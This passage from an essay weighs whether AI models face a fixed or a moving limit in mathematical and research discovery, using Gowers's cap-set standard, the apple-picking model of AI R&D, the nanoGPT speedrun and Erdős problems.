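None of these proofs shows how many dead ends the model explored first. To test judgement directly, researchers could have a model attempt problems whose answers they know, many times each, and pause every attempt a quarter of the way through. They would ask other copies of the model and some mathematicians which attempts will succeed, then let all the attempts finish and score the predictions. Unlike TASTE, which compares judgement with expert opinion, this test would compare it with the actual results.

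The test would also show how much money better judgement could save. Suppose one attempt in 11 succeeds and each costs $100, so a success costs $1,100 on average. If a model could recognise 80% of the failures after a tenth of the work and stop them there, without stopping any successes, a success would cost about $380.

Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove interesting theorems by studying how people do it. In September, he conceded in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) that language models can now clearly prove such theorems without insights into how people do it. He called this a case of the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat methods based on human understanding. This suggests that people could build a model with human judgement without knowing how that judgement works,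 but it doesn't show whether more computing power would be enough.

### The cap-set standard

In his August post, Gowers also said that to convince him they had cleared this hurdle, models would have to produce a proof as surprising to him as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem. That solution was a theorem about how large any cap set can be, whereas FunSearch's collection of 512 points, described earlier, was one example of a large cap set. A grid with n dimensions and three points to a side has 3^n points, and the best earlier limits were only slightly below that. The new limit was about 2.756^n, a vanishing share of the grid as n grows.

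Gowers says that proof impressed him because it greatly improved on the previous bounds, its method was unlike anything he had thought of trying, and mathematicians then rushed to find out what else the method could do. He adds that such a method should be hard to find by accident and come to seem natural in hindsight.

The Riemann proof easily meets the first condition. It is too early to judge the others, because people don't yet understand the method well enough to say whether it is natural or to apply it widely. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao uses the word "canonicalization" for giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", and much of that work is still to come for the Riemann hypothesis. Rubinstein notes that the team that shortened the Lean code also posted a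 readable edition, about four times as long as the compact one.

De Toffoli and Duede's complaint about missing insight would also count against the Riemann result under Gowers's standard. But that standard may be unfair to models that find correct arguments in a form people can't easily read. If somebody later rewrites the proof as ten elegant pages, they will have to decide how much of the elegance was already in the original.

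### The apple-picking model

Gowers describes a limit that better models would probably pass, but he doesn't say how to measure it. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a precise model of a limit that moves as AI agents improve. It treats discoveries as apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples but pick slowly, while an AI agent picks quickly but can reach only the lower ones, with better agents reaching higher.

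The share of discoveries that remain is

λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of discoveries that agents can make. The variables x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents make discoveries nobody has made yet at those levels of spending. The first term covers discoveries that both can make, and the second covers those that only people can make.

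Take an agent with a reach of 0.6 and a rate of 10, and people with a rate of 1. At first, money spent on the agent finds six times as much as money spent on people (0.6 × 10 against 1). The agent's advantage disappears as the easy discoveries run out, and spending should switch to people when x_A reaches

(1 / r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ)r_H)]

This comes to ln(13.5)/10, or about 0.26 units. By then 44% of the discoveries remain: the 40% the agent can't reach and 4% it hasn't found yet. If the same money had gone to people alone, 77% would remain. The agent has saved a lot of money, but it can't bring the remaining share below 40% however long it runs.

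Suppose a better agent has a reach of 0.8. Starting from an untouched tree, it should run for 0.36 units and would leave 22%, whereas people alone would leave 70% after the same 0.36 units. If it starts where the first agent stopped, it needs only another 0.24 units to get from 44% to 22%, while people alone would need 0.69. Each new agent therefore produces a burst of discoveries followed by a slowdown, which could be mistaken for a fixed ceiling if viewed without the burst.

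Cunningham and Shetty suggest measuring an agent by the point at which people with the same budget catch up with it. In the example, this is 0.92 units for the first agent and 1.61 for the second. Because the agent soon exhausts what it can reach, this point is close to −ln(1 − λ)/r_H. Doubling it therefore squares 1 − λ, the share out of reach. Two doublings would reduce that share from 40% to 16% and then to under 3%. If this measure grew as steadily as METR's time horizons have, the limit would soon be hard to notice.

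### Evidence from small language models and Erdős problems

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy ran an experiment called autoresearch, in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Over about two days, it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20 (3%), which together cut training time by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself. Most were adjustments to settings, and one kind changed the random seed, the number that sets the model's random starting point. A gain from a new seed is probably luck. Trying hundreds of changes to find the few that help is the fast, wide search that Gowers describes.

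The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes, an average of about 4% per record. Contributors credit AI systems with helping on four recent records. Two of these cut the time by 1.2% and 0.9%, both using standard programming techniques. By contrast, Muon, a new training method that people developed during the contest, cut the time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train much larger models such as Kimi K2.

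The contrast between human and AI work is less clear than these examples suggest. People set many records by importing known techniques or changing a single constant, and one imported technique gave a 30% speed-up. The AI systems also joined late, when the easiest gains had probably already been made. Still, Muon's wide adoption is the kind of later use that Gowers looks for, and no AI contribution to the speedrun had seen similar adoption by April.

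The evidence from mathematics comes from Tao, whom Cunningham and Shetty quote as saying that AI had helped solve fifty-odd Erdős problems, with about six hundred still open. He expected the next big advance in models to solve a few more. He compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, but are "really bad at creating partial progress".

That last judgement is out of date. The August result on zeta zeros and the quasi-Riemann result in October were both partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis, and about a quarter of the problems in OpenAI's October release were solved in special cases. The rest of Tao's account fits what happened in 2026, when stronger models solved problems that earlier ones had not.

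Cunningham and Shetty call their reading of the evidence very loose. In one place they estimate that an agent's work on an optimisation problem was worth about a week of professional labour as of March 2026, and in another about a month. They also stress that running an agent twice doesn't double this value, since the first run has already found the easy improvements.

### Where the picture is too simple

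The equation treats discoveries as independent, but in research one discovery often makes others easier. The August, October and November results all concern the zeros of the zeta function, and the later work could build on the earlier. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that each human discovery makes further discoveries by agents possible. If this happens often, the best plan is to return to the agent whenever people make a breakthrough, rather than run it once and then switch to people.

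The stock of discoveries is also treated as fixed, which may be reasonable in the short term for famous open problems. In September Willison quoted Tao's worry that people are mining good problems "in a non-renewable fashion", so that they could become scarce. But mathematicians keep posing new problems, and a new concept can open a whole field of them. Nobody knows how many discoveries remain, so researchers can measure an agent's reach only on a particular list of problems.

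Finally, the abrupt limit on what the agent can discover makes expensive discoveries look impossible for it. Suppose the first agent could also make the remaining 40% of discoveries, but at a rate of 0.1 per unit of spending instead of 10. People would make ten times as many of these discoveries for the same money, and the agent would seem unable to make them. If running the agent became a hundred times cheaper, it would make them at a rate of 10 and overtake people without becoming any more capable.

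### Telling a moving limit from a fixed ceiling

A limit can also move for a while and then stop. Cunningham and Shetty extend their equation to AI research, where each generation of agents makes discoveries that increase the reach of the next. Progress sustains itself if each gain in reach leads to a larger one. But if each gain is half as large as the last, successive agents might reach 60%, 70%, 75% and 77.5% of the discoveries and never pass 80%.

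The first two numbers in that series would be the same if reach were rising by 10 points a generation. The two cases differ only from the third generation, when the score is 75% in one case and 80% in the other. On a list of 100 problems, chance alone could easily produce a five-point difference. A list of 1,000 would be large enough to detect it fairly reliably, but it would have to include problems well beyond the current agents' reach, or the score would flatten because few unsolved problems were left.

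Researchers would need to choose the list of problems before the new models came out and have experts rank them by difficulty. Otherwise the apple-picking model could become circular, because Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one that an agent can pick. Each generation of models should then attempt the whole list at several budgets, up to the point where more money stops helping. A new model's reach has grown if its results level off at a higher point than the old model's, but if it only reaches the same point for less money, it has just become cheaper to run.

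The researchers should also record when people solve a problem on the list, and whether a model succeeded only after someone published a useful new idea. Without a human comparison, a plateau might mean only that the remaining problems are too hard for anyone. They should also report separate results for the problems that seem to need a new concept. The overall score could keep rising for years while the score on those problems stayed at zero. That would be the clearest sign of a fixed ceiling, which the 2026 results leave possible only for problems of this kind.
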